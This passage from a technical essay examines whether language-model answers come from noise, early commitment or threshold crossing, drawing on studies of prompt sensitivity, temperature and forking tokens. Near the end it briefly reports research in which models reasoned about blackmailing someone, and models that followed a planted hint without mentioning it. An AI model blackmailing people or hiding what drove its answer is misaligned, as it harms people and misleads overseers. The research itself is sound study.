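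The order of evidence gives a clear example in language models. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, presented letters one at a time and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. Only the counts matter, so an ideal counter gives every position the same weight. To estimate the weights that models actually used, they fitted

y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + error

where y is the final score difference between the two letters, b is a constant, and each x is +1 for one target letter, −1 for the other and 0 for any other letter. The weight w at each position indicates how strongly a letter there affects the final preference.

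When seven models answered directly, the last letters had by far the largest weights, the first had slightly raised weights and the middle letters had very little weight. Suppose there are five letters, and the last has a weight of 3 while the others have a weight of 1. In the sequence A A A B B, A totals 3 and B totals 4, so the model chooses B. If the order is B B A A A, it chooses A by 5 to 2. Both sequences contain three As and two Bs, so an experimenter who treats order as irrelevant would record the reversal as noise.

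Once the weight on each position is known, much of this variation may become predictable. The experimenter can then treat position as a known influence and call only the remaining variation "noise". The models' use of position was also hard to remove. After ten games with feedback on whether each answer was correct, the last letter had even more weight. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the weights became nearly equal, apparently because the models went back over the letters and counted them. For three of the seven models, the sampling settings also differed, so the reasoning may not explain the whole change.

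Can the four predictions tell noise apart from the systematic use of an irrelevant feature? Kumaran and colleagues suggest that they sometimes can. They imagine a model that has to say which of two items it has seen more often in an experiment, but cannot separate this from how familiar the items are in the wider world. The internal evidence is then

d = Δ(experiment) + Δ(world) + ε

and they point out that the predictions may fail if researchers consider only familiarity from the experiment.

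However, they may also hold. Suppose familiarity from the wider world is unrelated to familiarity from the experiment, and that it and ε are both normal with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum is also normal, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the whole folded X remains. The average size of d on errors falls from 0.96 at a strength of 0.5 to 0.64 at a strength of 2. The model passes every test even though it relies heavily on a feature it should ignore. The folded X therefore shows that the deviations have a suitable distribution, but not that they are unsystematic.

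Nuisance variation can still count as noise when the model uses it, since the definition refers to the correct answer and not to what the model uses. But that use limits what the word "noise" can explain. Accumulated noise is a plausible explanation if many small influences, largely unrelated to one another, push the answer in different directions. If one or two features predict most of the errors, the model has a bias, and "noise" only describes what the experimenter left out. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing how well the irrelevant features predict the deviations on new inputs.

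### Evidence for commitment or threshold crossing

If noise means variation in irrelevant input features, a model has committed to an answer at some layer when the state there would still produce that answer if those features changed. Showing the model another picture isn't enough to test this, because the new picture changes the computation from the first layer onwards.

A better test would combine two runs, using two pictures that contain the same evidence but lead the model to different answers. At a chosen layer, the test would copy the vector at the last token position from the first run into the second, then let the second run continue. The remaining layers can still draw on the second picture through attention. If the final answer usually matches the first run's, the copied vector had settled the answer firmly enough that the second picture's irrelevant features did not change it.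 If it usually matches the second run's, the answer was not yet settled at that layer. Repeating this at each layer would show where the model commits to an answer, if it does.

Threshold crossing predicts a different path from the ballistic model. Across pictures with the same evidence, the gap between the answers should wander from layer to layer, and the lead should change often until late in the pass. The amounts that different layers add should be largely uncorrelated, rather than sharing a sign from the start as in the ballistic model. Researchers need to examine the paths for individual items before averaging, because pooling items can easily hide a jump.

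The folded X gives some indirect evidence about errors. In the example with normal noise, a model at strength 2 is right on 97.7% of pictures. When it is wrong, it usually misses narrowly, and another picture with the same evidence would almost always give the right answer. Such errors look more like accidental crossings of the decision boundary than commitments to a wrong answer. The correct answers are stable across pictures, but this doesn't show how early the model settled on them, because the stability could come from the strong evidence that every picture contains.

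Confident errors in sharp CLEVR scenes are better candidates for commitment to a wrong answer. Researchers could render the same scene from several angles and ask the same question each time. If the error persisted, that would suggest a stable misreading of the scene, and the two-run test could then locate the layer where the wrong answer became settled.

The weights in the counting task can indicate whether a model settled on an answer partway through a sequence, because a system that does so should give little weight to what comes later. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that monkeys judging moving dots often do this, because they stop taking in evidence once it reaches a boundary. The language models that answered directly gave the last letters the most weight, so they probably did not usually settle on an answer early. Xue and colleagues caution that the weights describe only how the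 letters relate to the answer. The models might have kept no running total, or kept one and lost the earlier letters from it, and either would produce the same pattern.

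## Sensitivity to small changes in the prompt

A researcher can test how stable a model's answer to a particular question is by making small changes to the input. These might include rewordings, changes in formatting, reordered answer options, typing errors or tiny shifts in the vectors that represent the tokens.

### One prompt and its neighbours

Sampling many inputs with equally strong evidence, as in the contrast task, shows how reliable a model is on a type of question, whereas sampling the neighbourhood of one input shows how stable a single answer is under small changes. Suppose two models judge 100 pictures, each in many versions shifted by a few pixels. Model A is right on every version of 90 pictures and wrong on every version of the other 10. Model B is right on 90% of the versions of every picture. Both are right 90% of the time overall, but shifting a picture never changes model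 A's answer, while two randomly chosen versions of the same picture get different answers from model B 18% of the time.

A simple measure is the flip rate, the probability that a neighbouring prompt produces a different answer than the original prompt does. The rate depends on which neighbours the researcher includes and how probable each one is.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's output much more than resending it does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that look at images of a robot and score its progress on an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 when the researchers sent the same request ten times and 0.52 when they reworded the instruction, which is about 33 times as much variance.

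A tiny edit can also have a larger effect than a full rewording. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), models chose between two lettered options, one for flagging a text as harmful and one for letting it pass. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless ones. Swapping the two letters reduced this rate to 33%, so at least 64% of the verdicts on harmless requests changed. Rewording the policy instead reduced the rate to 49%. For Gemma-2-9B, swapping the letters reduced the rate from 34% to 14%, but rewording the policy barely changed it, to 35%.

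The unit used to measure a change also matters. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that replacing characters altered the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words at the same rate. They explain that one wrong letter can split a word into several unrelated tokens, whereas deleting a word leaves the other tokens intact. Part of the gap probably comes from measuring one rate in characters and the other in words. Replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, while deleting 10% of words removes only 10%. Deleting a word such as "not" can also change the correct answer, so the altered prompts don't all contain the same evidence.

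### How often rewording changes an answer

Early research focused on prompt format and overall scores. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a 2024 method called FormatSpread varied only features such as separators, capitalization and spacing. Another 2024 study tested 20 models on more than 6.5 million examples and found that rewording prompts could change the models' ranking. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the best and worst prompts differed by 45 percentage points.

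Overall scores can hide many changes in individual answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models reworded questions from four benchmarks, with deterministic decoding. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points. But on one set of factual questions, Qwen3-1.7B had the same accuracy on the original questions as it did by majority vote across the rewordings, even though the majority verdict differed from the original one on 23% of questions. The gains and losses had cancelled out. (The verdicts were correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a change from a wrong answer to no answer also counts.)

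Rewordings of the same school mathematics problem received conflicting verdicts on 15% of problems for GPT-4.1 and 48% for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model tested. These rates increase with the number of rewordings. If each of seven rewordings had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, 30% of problems would show at least one change. The majority verdict differed from the verdict on the original wording on only 3% of problems for GPT-4.1 and 18% for Qwen3-0.6B. Larger models and models that reasoned before answering were generally more consistent, so the rates are probably lower for the strongest current models.

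Some apparent flips happen because the new wording changes the question. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing words with synonyms lowered the accuracy of 23 models on a broad multiple-choice test by an average of 7.7 points, while changing sentence structure lowered it by 1.6. But one of the paper's examples replaces "Hierarchy of needs", a well-known theory's name, with "Ladder of necessities". A student who had learned the original name might hesitate too, so some of the loss probably comes from missing information.

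Thomas and Thomas (2026) handled this problem more carefully in *FormInv*. They asked nine models whether mathematical theorems were true, and flagged a rewording if at least six models failed it after getting the original right. Human annotators found that 7 of 15 rewordings of logical connectives such as "if and only if" were wrong, and the method had flagged all seven. The method could also remove valid rewordings that mislead most models, which would make the models look more stable than they are.

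Thomas and Thomas looked at 43 theorems that every model had judged correctly in their original form. At least one rewording changed the answer on 4.7% of them for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 gave almost no variation.

They also sampled eight answers to each prompt at temperature 0.7 to check whether the flips were near-ties. Of the theorems that Haiku knew, 37.5% had a rewording that changed the answer, and 35.4% had one where Haiku was right in at most a quarter of the samples. If "true" and "false" are the only likely answers, being right a quarter of the time at this temperature corresponds to a margin of about 0.8 in favour of the wrong answer. Eight samples give only a rough estimate, but rounding error seems too small to explain most of these flips.

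### How a difference grows across layers

Physicists describe the growth of small differences with a Lyapunov exponent, λ. If two nearby states start a distance d₀ apart, their distance after t steps is roughly

d(t) = d₀e^(λt)

If a difference of 0.001 becomes 0.008 over 10 layers, the Lyapunov exponent λ is ln(8)/10, or about 0.21 per layer, and the difference doubles every 3.3 layers. A negative exponent means nearby states converge. A deterministic system is chaotic if its exponent is positive and its states stay within bounds without ever settling into a repeating cycle.

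The exponent is strictly defined for infinitely small differences over an unlimited time. A forward pass has only between 6 and about 100 layers, so researchers have to use finite-time versions, as Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Farid also found that training makes each layer of the Pythia models stretch differences more, while the directions that consecutive layers stretch become less aligned. Alignment matters because a later layer can shrink differences that an earlier layer stretched. Suppose one layer triples differences in one direction and divides them by three in another. If the next layer does the same, differences in the first direction grow ninefold. If the next layer does the reverse, differences in both directions return to their original size.

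In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added small random shifts to the input vectors of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and tracked the resulting difference through its layers. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, doubling the initial shift doubled the difference, so the response was linear at this scale. Jaca and colleagues interpret the final shrinkage as commitment to a sharper prediction, but they did not test whether the prediction had become harder to change. The last layers could also be discarding information not needed to predict the next token.

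The effect of a shift can depend on its direction as well as its size. Islam and colleagues found that shifts of size 0.1 grew much more in some directions than in others. This was not true of tiny shifts, where rounding dominates.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied prompts with the same meaning but different templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between their internal states grew from almost 0 to about 70 across the layers. Liu and Chu relate this distance to the output with an approximate upper bound:

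|change in log-probability| ≤ size of gradient × distance between states

The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability of the correct answer changes as the state moves. With a gradient of size 0.1, two states 70 apart can differ in log-probability by up to 7. But the actual difference may be zero if the states differ only in directions that don't affect the log-probability.

Liu and Chu conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas an image classifier they tested brought pictures of the same class together. The comparison is uneven because they scaled the image vectors to length 1, which limits any distance to 2, so the distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Residual stream vectors usually get longer as layers add to them, and this alone would increase the distance between almost any two prompts. Comparing these distances with those between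 prompts that mean different things would give better evidence.

They also found that typing errors moved the states furthest, followed by formatting changes and then synonyms. When they removed the difference between two states at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to the change of template. This confirms that the difference affects the output, but the result is expected, since later layers then receive the same state.

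### How a difference grows across tokens

A small difference can persist for many tokens before it changes the output. In about 90% of the pairs of greedy runs that Jaca and colleagues compared, both runs initially chose the same tokens, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. The distance then jumped when the runs first chose different tokens. Jaca and colleagues describe this as an accumulated perturbation crossing a threshold, but their typical curve shows no steady accumulation before the jump. The jump looks more like the tie-breaking that Chu and colleagues found with rounding error. Because the distance grew in jumps, exponential curves usually fitted it poorly, and Jaca and colleagues could not reliably estimate an overall Lyapunov exponent.

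They also limited how far back the model could attend. With attention windows of intermediate length, the runs never diverged, because the model wrote enough identical tokens to push the altered prompt out of the window. With long windows, the prompt stayed inside the window and the runs eventually diverged. Attention to earlier positions therefore preserves the effect of the altered prompt while the two outputs are still identical.

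Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, found clearer chaos in a system that fed back the average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. Depending on the temperature and on a vector added inside the network, the loop either settled into repeating text or became chaotic. In the smallest model, changing only how the server grouped requests altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 repeating ones.

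Jones notes that this is not ordinary generation. When one token has nearly all the probability, a small change in the state hardly affects the weighted average, so differences carry through this step mainly when several tokens have substantial probability. Greedy decoding passes on only the identity of the most probable token. The results therefore don't show that a greedily decoded model is chaotic in the same way.

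Jaca and colleagues suggest that a model determines the later parts of a text as it writes. But two texts that diverge may still reach the same final answer, as Verma's results with prefix caching showed.

### Sensitivity needs something to amplify

A sensitive function gives the same output every time it gets the same input. For small changes in a single input, the standard deviation of the output is roughly

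SD(output) = |slope| × SD(input)

An output standard deviation of 1 can come from a slope of 50 and an input standard deviation of 0.02, or from a slope of 5 and an input standard deviation of 0.2. If the input doesn't vary, the output doesn't either, however steep the slope. A high flip rate may therefore reflect a sensitive model or a broad neighbourhood of prompts. In Jones's experiment, regrouping the requests slightly changed the rounding errors, and the chaotic loop amplified the differences.

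The accumulator model of the readiness potential is not chaotic. If two runs use the same random numbers but start from slightly different totals, the push and the noise are identical in both, so only the leak (k = 0.5) affects the difference between them. The leak shrinks that difference steadily, with a Lyapunov exponent of −0.5 per second. All the variation between ordinary trials comes from the noise that the model receives. A positive exponent in a language model would therefore show that small differences can become large, but it would not support an accumulation-of-noise account.

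### A stable answer may only reflect strong evidence

This model's answer stays the same under small changes to the prompt, but that doesn't show the model had committed to it. A committed model would keep its answer, and so would a model that computed its answer afresh for every wording, if the evidence were strong enough.

Suppose each of 32 layers adds an average of 0.5 to the right answer's lead, and each layer's contribution varies independently across the neighbours of a prompt with a standard deviation of 1. The final lead has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of about 5.7, so 99.8% of neighbours get the right answer. The right answer is already ahead for 92% of them at layer 8, although this model has no point of commitment because each layer only adds to the total.

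Measurements of medical models that interpret images fit the idea that answers are more stable when a case is clear-cut. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that rewording changed 74% of one model's predictions about chest X-rays, and that fine-tuning reduced this to 13%. In the fine-tuned model, answers that changed tended to have higher entropy, meaning the model had spread its probability more evenly over the options. When one answer that changed was compared with one that didn't, the changed answer had the higher entropy about 82% of the time. This shows that answers with a narrow lead are less stable, but not when the lead arose.

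The same confusion could affect the results on reasoning models. Boppana and colleagues could predict answers earlier on easy questions, which probably also have more stable answers. Difficulty alone could therefore produce a correlation between early prediction and stability across questions. A fairer comparison would match questions by the strength of their evidence and their final margin, then check whether the answers that became predictable earlier were also harder to change partway through.

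Copying a vector from one run into another can also make later evidence work against the early lead, if the first run has strong evidence for A and the second has equally strong evidence for B. In the 32-layer example, copying at layer 8 gives A a lead of 4 on average, but the remaining 24 layers subtract 12, so the model chooses B 92% of the time. Copying at layer 16 gives each answer half the time, and copying at layer 24 gives A 92% of the time. If the model had instead committed at layer 12, copying after that layer would nearly always give A, and the change from B to A would be abrupt for each pair of prompts.

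### Firm but different answers to similar prompts

A model whose answer changes with the wording could still have committed to that answer early. Rewording the prompt, like changing the picture, alters the computation from the first layer. It therefore tests how easily the computation can start in another direction, but gives little evidence of how firmly the model keeps to a direction once it has started.

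Suppose that each layer multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by 1.2, and that two wordings of a prompt start the gap at 0.01 and −0.01. After 32 layers the gaps are about 3.4 and −3.4, so the two wordings produce opposite answers. A shift of just over 0.01 at the start would reverse either answer, but the shift would have to be about 0.18 at layer 16 and about 0.8 at layer 24. The growth that makes the answer sensitive to wording, a positive Lyapunov exponent of 0.18 per layer, also makes each run's answer harder to reverse at later layers. A researcher who varied only the wording would see an unstable answer and miss that it becomes harder to reverse within each run.

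The flips in the theorem experiment could be of this type, since most persisted when Thomas and Thomas sampled repeatedly. But they recorded only answers, and sampling the final word measures the margin only at the end of the pass. They would have seen the same results if the margin for each wording had become large only in the last few layers.

Some flips also followed patterns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of rewordings that swapped the sides of a comparison, such as 0 ≤ √x for √x ≥ 0, while GPT-4o failed none. GPT-4o did worse when the rewording replaced a term with its definition. If such patterns hold on new theorems, Thomas and Thomas have found biases in how the models process certain wordings rather than accumulated noise.

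To tell the accounts apart, researchers need to record how answers change, track the activity during each run, and disturb the model after the proposed commitment point. The table gives the expected results.

| Account | Answers to slightly different prompts | Activity before the answer | Effect of a later disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early commitment | Stable, or firmly different for different wordings | One answer takes the lead early in each run and keeps it | Few answers change, even if the later evidence favours the other option |
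| Late threshold crossing | Often different, mostly with small final margins | The lead changes repeatedly until late in the run | Many answers change, and larger disturbances change more |
| Strong evidence without early commitment | Stable | The lead grows as later layers or tokens add evidence | Few answers change unless the later evidence favours the other option |

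## Sampling temperature

Sampling adds chance to the choice of each token without changing the prompt, whereas rewording a prompt changes the computation from the first layer onwards. Sampling is probably the most familiar candidate for noise in a language model, because sampled text differs between runs of the same prompt, much as behaviour differs between trials.

### Temperature as an amount of noise

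A decoder that samples divides every logit by a number called the temperature, T, before applying the softmax function. The probability of token i, with logit zᵢ, is then

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If there are only two tokens and their logits differ by g, the token with the larger logit has probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)) at temperature T. For a gap of 1, that probability is 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.99995 at T = 0.1.

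As T falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Hydari and Iqbal note an exception when two tokens tie exactly for first place. Each token's probability then approaches one half, so sampling doesn't always pick the same one. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so programs usually switch to greedy decoding at that setting.

Small chances of departing from the greedy choice add up over many steps, as flips from rounding do. If the leading token had a probability of 0.99 at each of 100 steps, a sampled run would choose the leading token every time in only 37% of runs.

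Adding noise directly to the logits gives the same probabilities. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, describe sampling in this way, using a result known as the Gumbel-max trick. The decoder draws a random number Gᵢ for every token in the vocabulary from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. It then picks the token with the highest value of

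zᵢ / T + Gᵢ

Multiplying every score by T doesn't change which token scores highest, so the decoder can equally pick the token with the highest zᵢ + T × Gᵢ. Temperature therefore sets the scale of the noise that the decoder adds to the logits. The noise on the gap between two tokens' logits has a standard deviation of about 1.8 × T. The BF16 rounding error that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured, 0.084, is about as large as the sampling noise at a temperature of 0.05.

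Suppose tokens A and B have logits of 2 and 1. The decoder divides each logit by the temperature T, adds a random number, and picks the token with the higher total. If the random numbers are 0.2 for A and 1.5 for B, the totals at T = 1 are 2.2 and 2.5, so the decoder picks B. At T = 0.5, the same random numbers give totals of 4.2 and 3.5, so it picks A.

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that these random numbers determine the whole text. In practice, as in the accumulator simulations, a pseudorandom generator supplies the numbers, and its starting value, the seed, determines all of them. A sampled run with a known seed is therefore as deterministic as a greedy one, and sampling noise means variation across seeds.

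The effect of a seed depends on the sampling method. Another common method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities and picks the piece where a single random number falls. Over many seeds, both methods choose any given token at the same rate. But if the logits in a particular run had been slightly different, the two methods could have chosen different tokens.

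*Gumbel Machine* (2026), a study of student writing, records the sampling noise behind one text, changes the prompt and replays the same noise on the new logits. Someone studying commitment could use this technique to separate the effect of a changed prompt or activation from the effect of a new random draw.

### What later passes receive from a draw

The decoder acts only after the last layer, so sampling noise cannot explain a build-up across the layers of one pass. It can drive a build-up across tokens, but only through the identity of the token it selects. If two seeds select the same token, the next pass is the same in both runs, even if one run came very close to selecting a different token. In the accumulator model of the readiness potential, by contrast, every noise term enters the total and then leaks away slowly.

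### Why the probability of an answer has no expected change

Suppose a model is going to end its response with "yes" or "no". After t tokens, let q be the probability that it will end with "yes" if the decoder samples the rest of the text by the same rule. Each possible next token w leads to a longer text with its own value of q, and the law of total probability gives

q(text so far) = Σ P(w | text so far) × q(text so far + w)

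The right-hand side is the average value of q after one more token, so the expected change is zero. For example, suppose q is 0.5. The next token is either "so", with probability 0.6, which raises q to 0.7, or "but", with probability 0.4, which lowers it to 0.2. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings. The process ends when the model writes its answer, and q is then 0 or 1.

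Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about the tokens themselves in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*. At each step they take the difference between the token the decoder chose and the probabilities the model had assigned. The running sum of these differences has an expected change of zero, and its average squared size depends only on how improbable the chosen tokens were. A choice between "so" and "therefore" can add as much to this average as a choice between "yes" and "no", so the average measures variation in wording, which may not affect the answer.

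For any model, if q starts at p, its squared changes add up to p(1 − p) on average by the time the model answers, or 0.25 when p is 0.5. Whether the model decides early or late affects when these changes occur, but not their average total.

Now consider only the runs that end in "yes". A run whose current value is q will end in "yes" with probability q, so choosing these runs gives each run a weight proportional to q. If V is the variance of q across all runs at a given token, the average among the chosen runs is

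E[q²] / p = (p² + V) / p = p + V / p

With p = 0.5 and V = 0.05, the average is 0.6 among the runs that end in "yes" and 0.4 among those that end in "no". V never shrinks as the text gets longer, so the average for the "yes" runs never falls. It reaches 1 at the end, when V equals p(1 − p).

Time-locked averaging produces a similar ramp before a movement. The runs in the "yes" group do have higher values of q along the way, but nothing has to be pushing them towards "yes". The average also hides how each run got there, as it does when jumps fall at different layers for different prompts. The average could climb smoothly even if q stayed at 0.5 in every run until a single token took it to 0 or 1.

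Individual values of q are more informative than the average. If q starts at 0.5, at most 56% of runs can ever reach 0.9 (0.5 divided by 0.9), and at most a tenth of those will end in "no". So at most about 11% of the runs that end in "no" can ever have reached 0.9. If q is estimated accurately, a high value is rarely followed by a "no".

Greedy decoding produces only one continuation, so q stays fixed at 0 or 1 from the first token, as the proof about greedy continuations implies. V and the rise are therefore both zero.

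### Forking tokens

A researcher can estimate q by cutting a response at some token, sampling many continuations and counting the answers. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to look for forking tokens, where swapping the token for another likely one greatly changes the outcome.

They first had GPT-3.5 write a response greedily. At each position they took every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten of them, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. They then weighted the answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them to get an outcome distribution for each position. Analysing one response took about a million sampled tokens, so they covered only about 30 questions in each of seven tasks.

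In one question, the model had to identify an American actress by her date of birth. For the first part of the response, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Then the greedy response named Mia Sara, and almost all the probability shifted to that wrong answer. In a physics question, the fork was the first digit of an acceleration, where "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. Some forks came at less obvious places, such as an opening parenthesis.

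Using a statistical test, Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in 63% of responses to a task about joining the last letters of names, 43% for a broad multiple-choice test, 7% for short stories and none for coin-flip puzzles. They also estimated how often a sampled run would finish without taking an alternative token that substantially changed the outcome distribution, which averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task.

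They suggest that forks at unexpected tokens may mean that models decide what to say as they write. The forks do show that, given the earlier text, the answer could still vary between seeds. But some forks occurred where the model first stated a fact the answer depended on, and a person reasoning aloud might also be undecided until that point.

An estimate from 30 continuations is also rough. If the true value is 0.5, the standard error is 0.09, so even a flat curve would look jagged. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Forking Fast*, using two 8-billion-parameter models and 100 multiple-choice questions. They again followed greedy responses and sampled continuations at a temperature of 1, but drew 200 continuations for each likely next token, and 1,000 for two of the questions.

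With more samples, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks. The disagreement between separate batches of continuations shrank almost exactly in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size, as pure sampling error would. Most of the jitter in the rougher curves therefore came from the measurement. Someone who saw only those curves might think the model's preference was drifting towards a threshold.

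The zero-expected-change result does not apply to these curves, because the response and its continuations follow different decoding rules. In the earlier example, greedy decoding always picks "so", and q always rises from 0.5 to 0.7. The result holds only if the decoder also sampled the original response, at the same temperature as the continuations.

Uncertainty about the next token is a poor guide to where a different choice of token would change the outcome. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) argues that this uncertainty is more about how to word the response than about what the outcome will be. The study compared two methods of choosing ten places to branch in one response to a competition mathematics problem. The first method chose the places with the most uncertain tokens. These captured a total change of 0.44 in the probability of a correct answer, and six of them came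 after success was already certain. The second method repeatedly interrupted the model to ask for its current answer and chose the places where that answer shifted most, which captured a total change of 1.56.

That curve used only 16 continuations per point. Near a probability of 0.5, two neighbouring estimates would differ by at least 0.25 about a fifth of the time through sampling error alone, so some of the eight turning points that the study marks may not be real. The broader comparison is more convincing, because a method based on shifts in the model's answer came first in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

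### Plans, calculations and gradual change

Reasoning models write much longer responses, so researchers often resample whole sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect response and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence at a temperature of 0.6.

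Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with an older method, which interrupts the reasoning and forces the model to answer immediately. Sentences that performed calculations changed the forced answers most, while sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the resampled outcomes most. The researchers explain that an earlier plan may already have made a calculation almost inevitable, even though the model cannot give the answer until it has done the calculation.

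q is therefore a limited measure of commitment. After a good plan, q may be close to 1 because nearly every continuation will carry out the same calculation, even though no internal state yet favours the resulting number. Similarly, when the calculator has just received 347 × 29, its answer is already determined, but no internal state favours it yet. A high q shows that the answer is stable across seeds, but a researcher still has to find an internal state that favours it.

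The outcome changed more gradually in *Thought Branches* (2025). Macar, Bogdan and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they picked a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied its first sentence, its first two sentences and so on into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time.

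The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the response, without jumping at any single sentence. The researchers concluded that the hint slightly biased many steps. As further support, they found that the word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, appeared 30% less often in hinted responses.

Part of this rise was guaranteed, because the sample included only responses that ended in the hinted answer. The hint may also have had a real effect, since the model wrote the sentences under a different prompt from the one used for the continuations. A useful control would be responses written without the hint that happened to end in the same wrong answer. If the rise were just as gradual in those responses, the hint would not explain its shape. Even so, the gradual rise within individual responses is the best evidence here that the outcome builds up in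 many small steps, because averaging cannot have produced it.

### Pushing before and after a fork

The Qwen3-4B study left open whether an intervention of the same strength changes fewer answers after a supposed commitment than before it. Zur, Geiger and colleagues made a very similar comparison with Llama-3.2 3B in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025). They computed a steering vector from the difference between the average activations of responses that ended in a chosen answer and those that didn't. They added the vector to the activations, starting at different tokens, and sampled ten continuations.

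In the main example, the model had to work out the percentage profit or loss on a book. It wrote "loss" at token 114, which shifted the outcome sharply from the correct answer, a 3% profit, to a 3% loss. Steering towards the profit answer worked fairly often before that token but almost never after it. Across tokens, the success rate of steering had a correlation of 0.57 with the original probability of the profit answer, with both on logarithmic scales.

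The steering continued through every later token, so starting later meant steering fewer tokens. That could explain a gradual decline but is unlikely to explain a sudden drop at one token. A more serious problem is that the text after the fork contained the word "loss", which a model steered towards "profit" would have had to contradict. The result supports the view that the model's commitment began when the decoder chose that token, and is not evidence of an earlier commitment.

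Zur and colleagues also trained simple probes to predict the outcome distribution from activations. The probes' error was 0.11 on Llama's own activations and 0.19 on those of a different model reading the same text. This suggests Llama's activations contain information about where its response may go that is harder to recover from the words alone. The evidence is modest, because there were only ten questions and the other model was smaller. The test tokens also came from the same responses as the training tokens, and neighbouring tokens usually have similar outcome distributions.

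Even a perfect probe could not predict with certainty which branch a sampled run will take at a fork. The token is drawn after the activations are computed, so the best possible prediction from the current state is the probability q. If q is 0.6, no probe can be right about the eventual answer in more than 60% of new continuations. Greedy decoding removes this limit because the text so far determines the answer. A probe that predicts greedy answers almost perfectly could therefore be reading a state from which sampling could easily produce a different answer.

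### What sampled continuations show about a greedy run

A greedy run contains no sampling noise, so such noise cannot cause anything in it. Results at positive temperatures are still relevant, because the activations at any token of a greedy response are the same whether the next token is chosen greedily or at random. Sampling continuations from that token therefore tests a state that occurs in the greedy run against a stated distribution of other token choices.

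If 99% of those continuations give the greedy answer, the answer doesn't depend on the exact wording that follows. If only 55% do, the answer is not committed with respect to sampling, even though the greedy run will still give it every time.

The greedy answer may not be the most common one. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 0.4, and B or C with a probability of 0.3 each. If A leads to "yes" and the others lead to "no", greedy decoding always gives "yes" while sampling gives "no" 60% of the time. In the question about the actress, too, the greedy response gave an answer that most sampled responses would not have given at the start. *Stochastic CHAOS* argues more generally that a single greedy output hides the range of outputs a model might produce.

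Forks are also where other disturbances could change a greedy answer. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) slightly altered the logits of a small Llama model by weakening a direction in its activations that favours common tokens. In three school mathematics problems, the original and altered greedy runs were identical up to one token, then diverged and reached different answers. In one, the original run wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and later left the birthday host out of the count. The altered run wrote "invited" instead of the comma and got the right answer. The paper presents these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how common such forks are.

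The smaller the gap between the top two logits at a fork, the more easily a disturbance can switch the token. In the physics question, the top two tokens have probabilities of 54% and 29%, which is a logit gap of about 0.6. That is about seven times the typical BF16 rounding error, so a change in server load would rarely reverse the choice, but a reworded prompt easily could.

The strength of the test depends on the temperature. With a logit gap of 3 between two tokens, sampling picks the lower-scoring one 4.7% of the time at T = 1 and 0.7% at T = 0.6. An answer that looks settled at the lower temperature may not be settled at the higher one, so any claim of commitment has to include the temperature.

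*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens. Tuning models to follow instructions and human preferences reduced this number by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a response it could fall from 12 to 1.2. The number also usually fell as a response went on. Resampling therefore disturbs a tuned model less, and it disturbs late positions less than early ones. Answers could appear to become more settled along the text only because resampling was becoming a weaker test.

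The type of disturbance also matters. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into models' reasoning about whether to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences had little effect on the final decision, but sentences with similar meanings that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some meanings they eliminated blackmail entirely. A researcher who had tried only the handwritten sentences might have concluded that the model was already committed.

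### Early commitment, accumulation and single draws

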